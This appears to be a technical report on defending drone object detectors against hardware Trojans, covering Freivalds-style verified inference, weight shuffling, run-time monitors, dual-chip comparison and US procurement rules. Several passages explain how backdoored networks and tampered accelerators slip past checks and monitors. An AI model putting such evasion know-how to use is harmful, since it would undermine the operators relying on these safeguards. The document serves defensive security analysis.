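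Multiplying two matrices of size $n \times n$ in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications, and one round of the check takes $3n^2$. For $n = 512$, that is about 134 million compared with 786,000, or 1/171 as many. Twenty independent rounds miss an error with a probability of at most $1/2^{20}$, less than one in a million, and together take 12% of the multiplications needed for the full product.

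Drawing $r$ from a larger range reduces the number of rounds needed. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) drew it from about a million values and ran two rounds per layer, which lets an error through about once in a trillion attempts.

The checker must choose $r$ after the chip has returned its answer. If the chip had received $r = (1, 0)$ in advance, it could put any error in the second column without being detected. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a version that fixes the claimed product before drawing the secret column.

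The basic check saves nothing when a layer multiplies a single row of inputs by a matrix, as the last layer of a classifier does for one picture, because computing $Br$ takes as much work as the layer itself. But the weights in $B$ stay the same from picture to picture, so Tramèr and Boneh compute $Br$ once in advance and keep $r$ secret. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs, checking a picture then takes 5,096 multiplications instead of about 4.1 million. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) warns that the reused secret can leak over many queries, so a drone would probably need a new $r$ from time to time.

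### What the check catches on a drone

The check shows whether the chip multiplied the right numbers correctly, not whether the label is true.

| Source of a wrong label | Caught? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The chip replaces weights | Yes | The checker uses its own copy of the genuine weights |
| The chip alters a product or a logit | Yes | The returned numbers no longer equal the product |
| The model has a backdoor in its weights | No | The chip correctly computes a malicious network |
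| Someone feeds in a false camera picture | No | The chip correctly processes the wrong picture |
| Someone tampers with the checking processor | No | Nothing trustworthy remains to do the check |

When a check fails, the processor still lacks the right answer. It can recompute the layer itself, which is slow, or discard the frame and warn the operator. If it discards frames without a warning, the attacker can still hide a truck from the operator.

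The checking processor should be on a separate chip. The Black Widow's processor has CPU cores and an accelerator on the same chip, so someone who tampered with its design could alter both. The checking processor also has to do the steps between the multiplications itself, such as setting negative numbers to zero. These steps are a small part of the work, about 1.5% of the calculation in VGG16, a large image classifier that Tramèr and Boneh tested.

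Moving the data is harder, because the accelerator has to send out its results after every layer, including many that would normally stay on the chip. For VGG16, this came to more than 50 MB per image. At 25 images per second, a drone would have to move over 1.25 GB per second between the two chips.

The checker also needs the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, is not enough on its own for Freivalds' check. If the company that trained a drone's detector wants to keep the weights secret, it must run the check inside its own software or provide another form of proof.

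### What verified inference costs

Counting multiplications underestimates the time the check takes. Veit ran ten rounds of the check on three chips, each time on the chip that did the multiplication, and measured the extra time. The table compares these measurements with the share of multiplications that the formula predicts.

| Matrix size $n$ | Predicted | Apple M5 | AMD MI300X | NVIDIA H100 |
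|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.9% | 42% | – | 407% |
| 1,024 | 2.9% | 27.8% | 330% | 185% |
| 4,096 | 0.7% | 5.3% | 14.3% | 8.1% |
| 16,384 | 0.2% | 0.92% | 1.25% | 1.06% |

On the H100, checking a product of size 512 took four times as long as computing it, because large GPUs are built for big blocks of multiplication and the check spends most of its time waiting for memory. The overhead was much lower on the M5, a laptop chip, but no one has published the same measurements for a drone's processor.

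Tramèr and Boneh tested whole networks. Their trusted processor was an enclave, a protected area of an Intel desktop CPU that the rest of the computer cannot read or change, and an untrusted GPU did the multiplications. For most networks, this was 6 to 20 times as fast as running everything in the enclave. Converting the networks to integers reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

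Checking the GPU's work is still much slower than using the GPU unprotected. MobileNet, a classifier for small devices, ran at 900 pictures per second on the GPU alone, 16 in the enclave, and about 58 on the GPU with checking, which is 3.6 times the enclave's speed. That would be enough for a drone's camera if the detector were equally small. But a 640 × 640 frame has about eight times as many pixels as the 224 × 224 pictures such classifiers normally use, and if the work grew in proportion, the rate would fall to about 7 per second. The CPU drew 30 watts and the GPU 85, compared with 2.4 watts for the FPGA detector described earlier.

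*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) avoids the traffic between layers by making the untrusted computer prove its work. The computer provides a result for the last layer, and the checker tests this claim at a random point, which turns it into a claim about the layer before. They repeat this until only a claim about the original picture is left, which the checker can test directly. A false claim has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing.

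The proof added less than 5% to the untrusted computer's work, and the two sides exchanged less than 8 KB. The checker did between 1/8 and 1/80 of the work of running the network. However, the method cannot handle the usual step of setting negative numbers to zero, so it needs networks in which each neuron squares its input instead. Ghodsi and colleagues tested networks of three and four layers on handwritten digits and speech, which are far simpler tasks than finding trucks from the air. They also checked inputs in batches to save work, but a drone that waited for 25 frames would get its answer a second late.

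Most current work is about language models on rented servers. Merbaum and colleagues avoid Slalom's reusable secret by preparing an encoded copy of the weights in advance. The encoding spreads a single wrong output over many numbers, so checking a few of them at random has a good chance of catching the error. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the checker's work took 7.27 ms, compared with 135 ms for the multiplication itself. Those times include hiding the input from the server, which a drone would not need.

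Full proofs are still far too slow for video. Merbaum and colleagues cite FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that needs 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove a single word fragment of a language model's answer, and about 21 seconds to check the proof. *Sable* (2026) proves that a model's output is exact to the last bit, but its proofs reveal a little about the weights. The paper estimates that a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs. If a drone could produce one proof per frame, it would reach that number in 13 minutes.

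These systems show that checking a large calculation can take much less computation than repeating it, at least for some kinds of network. None has run an object detector on a drone, and the most efficient ones need a fast connection and a checker with spare power.

### Reordering the weights

Warnecke and colleagues suggest a way to disable their own Trojan without finding it. The Trojan replaces the weights at certain memory addresses, so the drone maker can change which weights are stored there. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, does this without changing an integer network's results. The Trojan would then replace the wrong weights, which might cause visible errors or have no effect, but is unlikely to make the network mistake stop signs for right-of-way signs.

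A drone maker could use a different order for every aircraft. This would make a captured drone much less useful, since its copy of the network would reveal only that aircraft's order. The maker would have to compile and sign a separate file for each drone, but the calculation in flight would take no longer.

Changing the order on every run gives an attacker even less to exploit, but adds more overhead. *BlackJack* (2023) describes hardware that does this to stop attackers from learning a network's weights through side channels. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) reports that its method takes 4% longer than an older shuffling method for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for one of 1,000, so the overhead compared with no shuffling is higher. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a stronger technique, hiding which memory addresses the chip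 uses, as unrealistic for accelerators because they read so much memory.

Reordering does little against *HAMLOCK* if the malicious company also prepares the network for the chip, because the company can adjust the circuit's targets to match any order. Reordering also would not stop a counter from corrupting results, although shuffling the output classes could prevent the attacker from choosing which wrong label appears.

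### Watching the network while it runs

A run-time monitor records the values inside a network during normal operation and raises an alarm when they look unusual. Swarup Bhunia proposed this check to Help Net Security. In principle, it could detect *HAMLOCK*, because the attack's patch makes a few neurons produce unusually high outputs.

IBD-PSC and TED, the two tools that look inside the network, did no better than guessing. A monitor designed for this attack might do better, but Amgain and colleagues did not test one. Warnecke and colleagues think monitoring neurons could help against their Trojan but would add "significant overhead" and defeat the purpose of having an accelerator. Neither group gives a figure for the overhead.

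If the tampered chip supplies a monitor's readings, the attacker may be able to falsify them. Recomputing the values on another processor avoids this problem but takes as much work as running the network again. Watching only the final logits takes far less computation. If ordinary logits rarely exceed 5, this could reveal a *HAMLOCK* circuit that raised a car logit from 3.2 to 13.2, but it would not reveal a replaced weight that raised the logit from 3.2 to 3.36.

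### Two chips from different suppliers

A drone with two accelerators can run the same detector on both and compare the results in flight. If the chips come from different companies, an attacker would have to tamper with both in matching ways to get the same false result. Skydio's X10D carries an NVIDIA and a Qualcomm processor, though both may be in use for other tasks.

The two chips will rarely produce identical numbers, because each company's software quantizes the network differently. The drone therefore has to compare detections, for example by checking that each box from one chip matches a box of the same class in nearly the same place from the other. Veit cites tests of tens of thousands of generated models in which an AMD chip agreed with an NVIDIA H200 on 99.8% of models, an Intel chip on 99.6%, a Huawei chip on 94.9% and an Apple chip on 85.9%. These rates are per model, not per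 video frame, and the disagreements include software faults, but they show how much the choice of the second chip can matter.

Even rare disagreements between untampered chips would be a nuisance at video speed. If two such chips disagreed on one frame in 500 (an assumed rate), the operator would get three false alarms a minute. Requiring several disagreements in a row before raising an alarm would remove most of these, much as majority voting over frames removes brief errors in a label, but it would also miss a Trojan that acts on only one frame at a time.

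A second accelerator shortens the flight because it draws on the same battery. If a drone needs 200 watts to fly for 40 minutes and the extra chip and its memory need 10 watts (all assumed figures), the flight would be about two minutes shorter, and the added weight would shorten it a little more. If the two chips work in parallel and take 20 ms and 33 ms, waiting for the slower one adds 13 ms, but both still finish within the 40 ms between frames at 25 frames per second. The drone could also show the faster result immediately and correct it if the other chip disagrees.

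Checking only a random sample of frames takes less time and energy. A separate CPU like the one mentioned earlier, which needed 2.8 seconds and 6.33 joules per image, could recheck about one frame in 70 while using about 2.3 watts. If a patch on a truck's roof is in view for 3 seconds, or 75 frames, the CPU has about a 66% chance of rechecking at least one of them, rising to 96% over three such passes. The frames have to be chosen at random because a regular schedule could keep missing a Trojan that corrupts every fifth result.

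A disagreement between two chips does not show which one is wrong. A third chip would allow a majority vote, but it would use more power and add weight. Alternatively, a computer on the ground could recheck the saved frame after landing. If the detector itself has a backdoor, both chips will make the same mistake and the comparison will not raise an alarm. The same can happen with chips of different brands if they contain the same licensed IP core or come from the same foundry.

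## What procurement rules for military drones check

American procurement law deals almost entirely with origin, meaning the country or company that made the drone and, under some rules, its components. A military buyer can also test how the parts behave, for example by comparing a chip's logits with those from a trusted computation.

Checking which company a chip comes from can make a hardware backdoor less likely. Banning chips from a foreign-owned company removes a point of access that the NSA rates as easy. But a chip altered by a rogue engineer at an approved American company would still pass the check, because it comes from an approved source.

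The table lists the main US rules on drones, chips and AI as they stood in autumn 2026.

| Rule | What the buyer or seller checks | Does it cover the inference processor? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 848 | Whether the drone or certain parts come from China | Not named | Law since December 2019 |
| American Security Drone Act | Whether a listed company made or assembled the drone | Not named | In force, expires in December 2028 |
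| Section 5949 | Whether certain companies designed, made or supplied any of the chips | Yes, like any other chip | Ban starts in December 2027 |
| FCC Covered List | Whether the drone or its critical components come from abroad | Not named, and probably not covered | Applies to new models, but not to military sales |
| Section 1513 | Up to the Pentagon | Not named, but possibly covered | Law since December 2025; the Pentagon has to write the requirements |
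| GSA clause on AI | How suppliers handle government data in language models | No | Takes effect on 19 October 2026 |

### Laws against Chinese drones

Section 848 of the 2020 defence authorisation act, one of the annual laws that set US military policy, bars the Pentagon from buying or operating a drone from China or from a Chinese company. Wifcon's *Prohibition on Operation or Procurement of Foreign-Made Unmanned Aircraft Systems* reproduces the text. The ban also covers any drone that has a Chinese flight controller, radio, data transmission device, camera or gimbal (a motorised camera mount), or that relies on Chinese operating software, ground control systems, data storage or network connections. The Pentagon can waive the ban in individual cases by certifying to Congress that the purchase is in the national interest.

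Most of these parts collect, carry or store data, so Congress was probably worried about drones that spy on their owners. The text does not mention AI chips that recognise objects. A drone with an American camera and a Chinese AI chip could therefore comply, unless the chip shared a board with the flight controller and the Pentagon treated the two as one part.

The retailer Blue Skies Drone Shop writes that Congress added Russia, Iran and North Korea to the ban in 2022, and that a drone may still contain some parts from these countries. The shop is a weak source on the law, but its second claim fits the 2019 text, which bans particular parts but not the components inside them.

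The restrictions have since spread well beyond the Pentagon, as the drone-computer maker ModalAI notes in a September 2026 update of *What the New Defense Acts Mean for Drone Developers* (2020). The American Security Drone Act applies to federal agencies generally. Its contract clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), requires contractors to search a government website for a list of banned companies before they offer or use a drone. Since 22 December 2025, contractors have also been barred from flying these companies' drones in contract work or buying them with federal money. The rules expire on 22 December 2028, according to *FAR Council Issues Interim Rule Prohibiting Procurement and Operation of Certain Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, but the prohibitions in existing contracts continue.

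This check takes a few minutes and covers only the name of the drone's manufacturer or assembler, so Teal could put any chip in the Black Widow without changing the result.

### The ban on three Chinese chipmakers

From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the 2023 defence authorisation act bans US federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, a large Chinese foundry, or from the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The FAR Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, proposed a rule for carrying out the ban in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). The council gives hardware backdoors as one reason for the ban and says the risks become far harder to find and fix once a chip is inside a finished product.

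The ban applies to any chip that one of the three companies "designed, produced, or provided", so it is the only one of these rules that clearly covers a drone's inference processor. It would apply to an American company's accelerator if SMIC manufactured it, and to CXMT memory beside the accelerator, which holds the neural network's weights while the network runs.

The US government can add other companies with ties to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Unless it does, the rule does not ban chips from other Chinese firms. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, whose card chips contained the hidden command that Quarkslab described, is not one of the three companies the rule already names.

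Under the proposed rule, a company that wants to sell to the government would check its products as follows:

1. List: it works out which of its products contain electronics.
2. Search: it looks for the makers of the chips on a Commerce Department website, on suppliers' and manufacturers' websites, or with commercial tools for tracing supply chains.
3. Ask: if the search does not settle the matter, it asks its suppliers, who may have to ask theirs.
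4. Certify: it states in its offer that it has made a reasonable inquiry and is not offering any banned chips. If it has found some, it discloses them, and the agency can apply an exception, seek a waiver or choose another supplier.
5. Report: if it learns of a banned chip after winning the contract, it tells the agency within 72 hours.

Nobody examines a chip at any of these steps. The FAR Council expects 45,900 main contractors to spend 12 hours each per year on the inquiry and certification, or 550,800 hours in total, and 229,500 subcontractors to spend about 4 hours each. Twelve hours is enough to write to suppliers and read their answers, but far too little to inspect even one chip under a microscope. The council expects about 5% of the main contractors to disclose banned chips before a contract and 1% to report them afterwards. It estimates that the rule will cost a total of $1.86 billion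 over ten years.

The rule gives companies a good reason to report a banned chip in another firm's product, because a contractor that does so promptly cannot face civil liability for what it reported.

The ban leaves several gaps for drones. The military can keep drones it acquired before the deadline and buy spare parts for them that contain the same chips. Replacement parts give an attacker another opportunity to tamper. Commercial products with no alternative source get an extra year, until 23 December 2028. After that, an agency can obtain renewable waivers of up to two years each.

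For critical systems, which include military command systems and weapons, the rule also covers equipment that works with a product containing a banned chip. The FAR Council gives the example of a ground control station that has no banned chips but controls a drone that has one.

### Records of the parts inside

The FAR Council considered requiring a hardware bill of materials, a list of every part in a product, usually with its maker and part number. It decided against this for now because few electronics companies use such lists and the requirement would have added to the cost. It considers certification sufficient because companies know they could face penalties for breaking the rule. Penalties discourage lying, but they don't help if an honest contractor relies on wrong information from a supplier three levels down.

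A bill of materials would help identify the affected drones after someone found a Trojan, although it would not reveal the Trojan either. If investigators found a Trojan in one production batch of an accelerator, a programme that had recorded every chip's batch number could ground only the drones with chips from that batch. Without those records, it would have to ground every drone with that type of chip, or open them all to read the markings. Even a complete bill of materials usually omits the IP cores inside each chip, so it would be less useful if the Trojan came from a licensed design that several chip companies had used.

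### Foreign drones and the FCC

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves radio equipment for sale in the US. In December 2025 it put foreign-made drones and their "critical components" on its Covered List, which blocks approval of new models. This applies to every foreign country, allies included. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) names these components:

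- data transmission devices and communications systems
- flight controllers, ground control stations and other controllers
- navigation systems
- sensors and cameras
- batteries and battery management systems
- motors

The definition does not list inference processors, although it says the list is not complete and includes any software associated with the parts. In a fact sheet on the rule, the FCC (2026) says it understands critical components to be parts designed and intended mainly for drones. A general-purpose camera does not count, even if somebody could mount it on a drone. By the same reasoning, the QRB5165 and the Jetson Orin probably don't count, since their makers also sell them for robots and other machines.

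The security assessment behind the listing is more relevant to tampered accelerators than the list of components is. It warns that foreign governments might tamper with particular devices or "subtly degrade the performance" of drones and their parts. The remedy is to make the parts in the US. Applicants must certify in good faith that their equipment is not foreign, but the FCC does not require any specific document as proof.

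The listing has little direct effect on military purchases, because drones built only for federal agencies generally don't need FCC approval. It matters more to companies that sell the same drone to both the military and civilians. Until 1 January 2027, drones and components on the Pentagon's approved list are exempt, as are products that meet the "Buy American" standard for domestic goods.

### New rules for AI suppliers

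The 2026 defence authorisation act could lead to checks of behaviour. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025), orders the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys. These must address counterfeit parts, poisoned training data and tampering with AI systems. The provision covers an AI system and "all associated components", with code, weights, data and evaluation software as examples. It does not mention chips, but the Pentagon could reasonably count an accelerator as an associated component.

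The act directs the Pentagon to concentrate on the most capable AI systems, so a small drone's detector is unlikely to be an early priority. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of any new requirement against how much it would slow development. Congress asked for a progress report within 180 days, by mid-June 2026.

A companion provision, Section 1512, requires a security policy for all the AI the Pentagon uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists counterfeit parts among the risks the policy must cover. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives deadlines of 180 days for the policy and 31 August 2026 for a report on threats and security measures.

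The Pentagon will apply the Section 1513 requirements to suppliers through defence contracts and its cybersecurity certification for contractors, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains. However, it has halted the next phase of that certification, and Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* attributes the halt partly to companies' trouble meeting existing standards.

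In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency of the US government, drafted a much broader origin rule that would have banned AI components made, developed or controlled by non-American entities. GSA dropped the ban in June after criticism from industry, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The final version applies only when the government buys a system in which a large language model is an important feature, so it would not cover a network that detects trucks in images. Even when the clause does apply, contractors can rely on their subcontractors' own attestations and existing certificates to show that the subcontractors handle data safely, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

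### Approved drones and self-reported parts

The Pentagon's Blue List names complete drones that it has approved, and the Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft system) Framework names companies that sell approved parts, so military buyers do not have to trace every drone's parts themselves. In mid-2026, War on the Rocks, a defence website, counted 67 drones on the list and 135 companies in the framework, and described the supply chains of both groups as government-verified.

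Checks are looser for companies that are not on the Blue List. Hundreds of these American and allied companies sell drones or parts to the US government, and many self-report that they comply with the defence acts. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a trade body, offers an intermediate option called the Green List, for which independent evaluators check a company's claims.

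Before approving drones for the Blue List, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that started the list, checked their components against the procurement laws and assessed their cybersecurity. Such an assessment can find an open network port or an unprotected update system, which are far more common than hardware Trojans, but it is unlikely to find a circuit that stays dormant until the chip processes an image of a truck with a certain patch on it.

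In a simplified infographic, the website War on the Rocks sorts American drone suppliers into eight groups: airframes, data links, payloads, flight stacks, batteries, cameras, motors with rotors, and navigation. Onboard computers have no separate group, though they might come under payloads or flight stacks. Like the laws, this grouping treats the chip that interprets the video as a detail of another part.

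Public lists also help attackers, who can look up the approved products and then find their suppliers, for example from Lantronix's announcement about the Black Widow. The military would probably still publish the lists, since buyers across many units need to know what they can order.

### Trusted foundries and their limits

The Pentagon has a stricter system for chips designed specifically for military use. Its Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits suppliers for individual steps such as design, mask-making, manufacture, packaging and testing. Assessors examine who owns a company, who has access to the work, and how the company protects chips and design files between steps. An attacker targeting an accredited foundry would generally need an insider with a security clearance.

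Accreditation applies to a company's procedures and does not involve inspecting each chip. If a design contains a Trojan in a licensed IP core, an accredited foundry will manufacture the chip with the Trojan in it.

The larger problem for drones is that the best accelerators come from factories outside the accreditation system. GlobalFoundries, the main accredited manufacturer of advanced digital chips, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018, and its finest process is about 12 nm. Samsung makes NVIDIA's Jetson Orin on an 8 nm process. A military programme could order its own accelerator from an accredited foundry, but the chip would probably do less work per watt, and the programme would have to pay for the design. An assumed design cost of $50 million, spread over 2,500 drones, would add $20,000 to the price of each one.

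Few programmes would pay that for a small reconnaissance drone. Most buy a commercial processor instead and rely on the chip company's own controls. These may be very good, since Qualcomm and NVIDIA have a lot to lose from a tampered product, but the buyer cannot verify them the way an accreditor can.

### A camera that contacted China

A British case shows what testing a device's behaviour can add. In 2026, routine cyber testing found that cameras for Royal Navy sea drones built by the company Kraken were contacting an internet address in China. TechRadar's *Made in China, flying for Britain*, an opinion article by a partner at the consultancy Avella Security, describes the messages as "heartbeat" signals, which a device sends regularly to report that it is switched on. They came from parts that another company had supplied for the cameras. The affected cameras were then disconnected from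 the internet and the vulnerabilities were closed.

According to the article, there is no evidence that anyone obtained Ministry of Defence data or images. Even a heartbeat signal alone reveals when a device is on and for how long, which an intelligence service could combine with other information about exercises or deployments. But no public evidence shows that the signals revealed the position of a ship or drone.

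The testers found the signals because they looked at what the camera did. A check of origin could easily have missed the problem. Section 848, for example, bans cameras from China or from Chinese companies but does not mention the parts inside a camera, so a British or American manufacturer could build in a Chinese communications component and still comply.

Nothing in the public account suggests a hardware Trojan. Heartbeat messages are a common function of software in connected devices, and no one has reported a malicious change to a circuit. The signals did not alter the picture or anything the drone might have recognised in it. Disconnecting the cameras from the internet stopped the signals, whereas a Trojan in an accelerator would keep working on a drone with every radio switched off.

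A routine test that records all network traffic can detect a message to China and its destination address, because the message has to leave the device. The same test would not detect a tampered accelerator, even if it labelled every truck a car, because the wrong labels travel along the same path and in the same format as correct ones.

The TechRadar article proposes judging a part by what it can see, what it can do, whether it can communicate on its own and whether someone can change its behaviour. An inference accelerator would rank high on these criteria because it processes every frame and its output determines what the drone reports. The article recommends scrutinising cameras, radios, sensors and programmable parts most closely, and creating a shared store of vetted components. It warns that the store would need constant updating because manufacturers change their software and substitute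 parts.

### What it costs to avoid Chinese parts

Ukraine has had more reason than most countries to look for suppliers outside China, but has found it hard. *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites a dozen Ukrainian manufacturers who still get most of their magnets, motors, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells from China. Oleksandr Yakovenko of the defence company TAF Industries estimated that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60% and reduce production by a similar amount.

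If the cost of a drone rose by 60%, the same budget would buy 37.5% fewer drones. An army that loses drones every day would notice the shortfall immediately but might never encounter a tampered chip. Yakovenko and other executives said the trade-off was not worth it.

Some manufacturers have still reduced their reliance on Chinese parts. Vyriy, which builds attack drones, relied on China for nearly 90% of its components three years ago and now gets 70% to 80% of them from Ukraine. Chinese thermal cameras are harder to replace. Ukrainian companies design their own, but they import the sensors and lenses. China has plenty of germanium, a key material for the lenses, and sells the lenses far more cheaply than European suppliers do.

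An origin rule that relied on shipping documents could miss Chinese parts shipped through other countries. In Ukraine's customs figures, the share of imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90% in early 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026. But many parts recorded as coming from Poland or the Czech Republic were very likely Chinese products that had passed through those countries.

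SAFE, the European Union's €150 billion defence loan programme, generally limits parts from outside the EU, its closest partner countries and Ukraine to 35% of the cost of a product's components. The limit may help European and Ukrainian manufacturers, but it does little to control where a single chip comes from. If a drone's components cost $10,000 and its accelerator module $300 (both assumed figures), the module accounts for 3% of the total and could come from almost anywhere.

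Ukrainian officials and manufacturers worry mainly that China could cut off their supplies or favour Russian buyers. Andrii Taganskyi, an executive at the camera developer Odd Systems, told the Associated Press that if China stopped production for Ukraine, "we are blinded". Chinese export controls have already caused delays, raised prices and pushed Ukrainian companies towards intermediaries in other countries. Each intermediary handles the parts before they reach the drone and makes it harder for the buyer to find out who made them.
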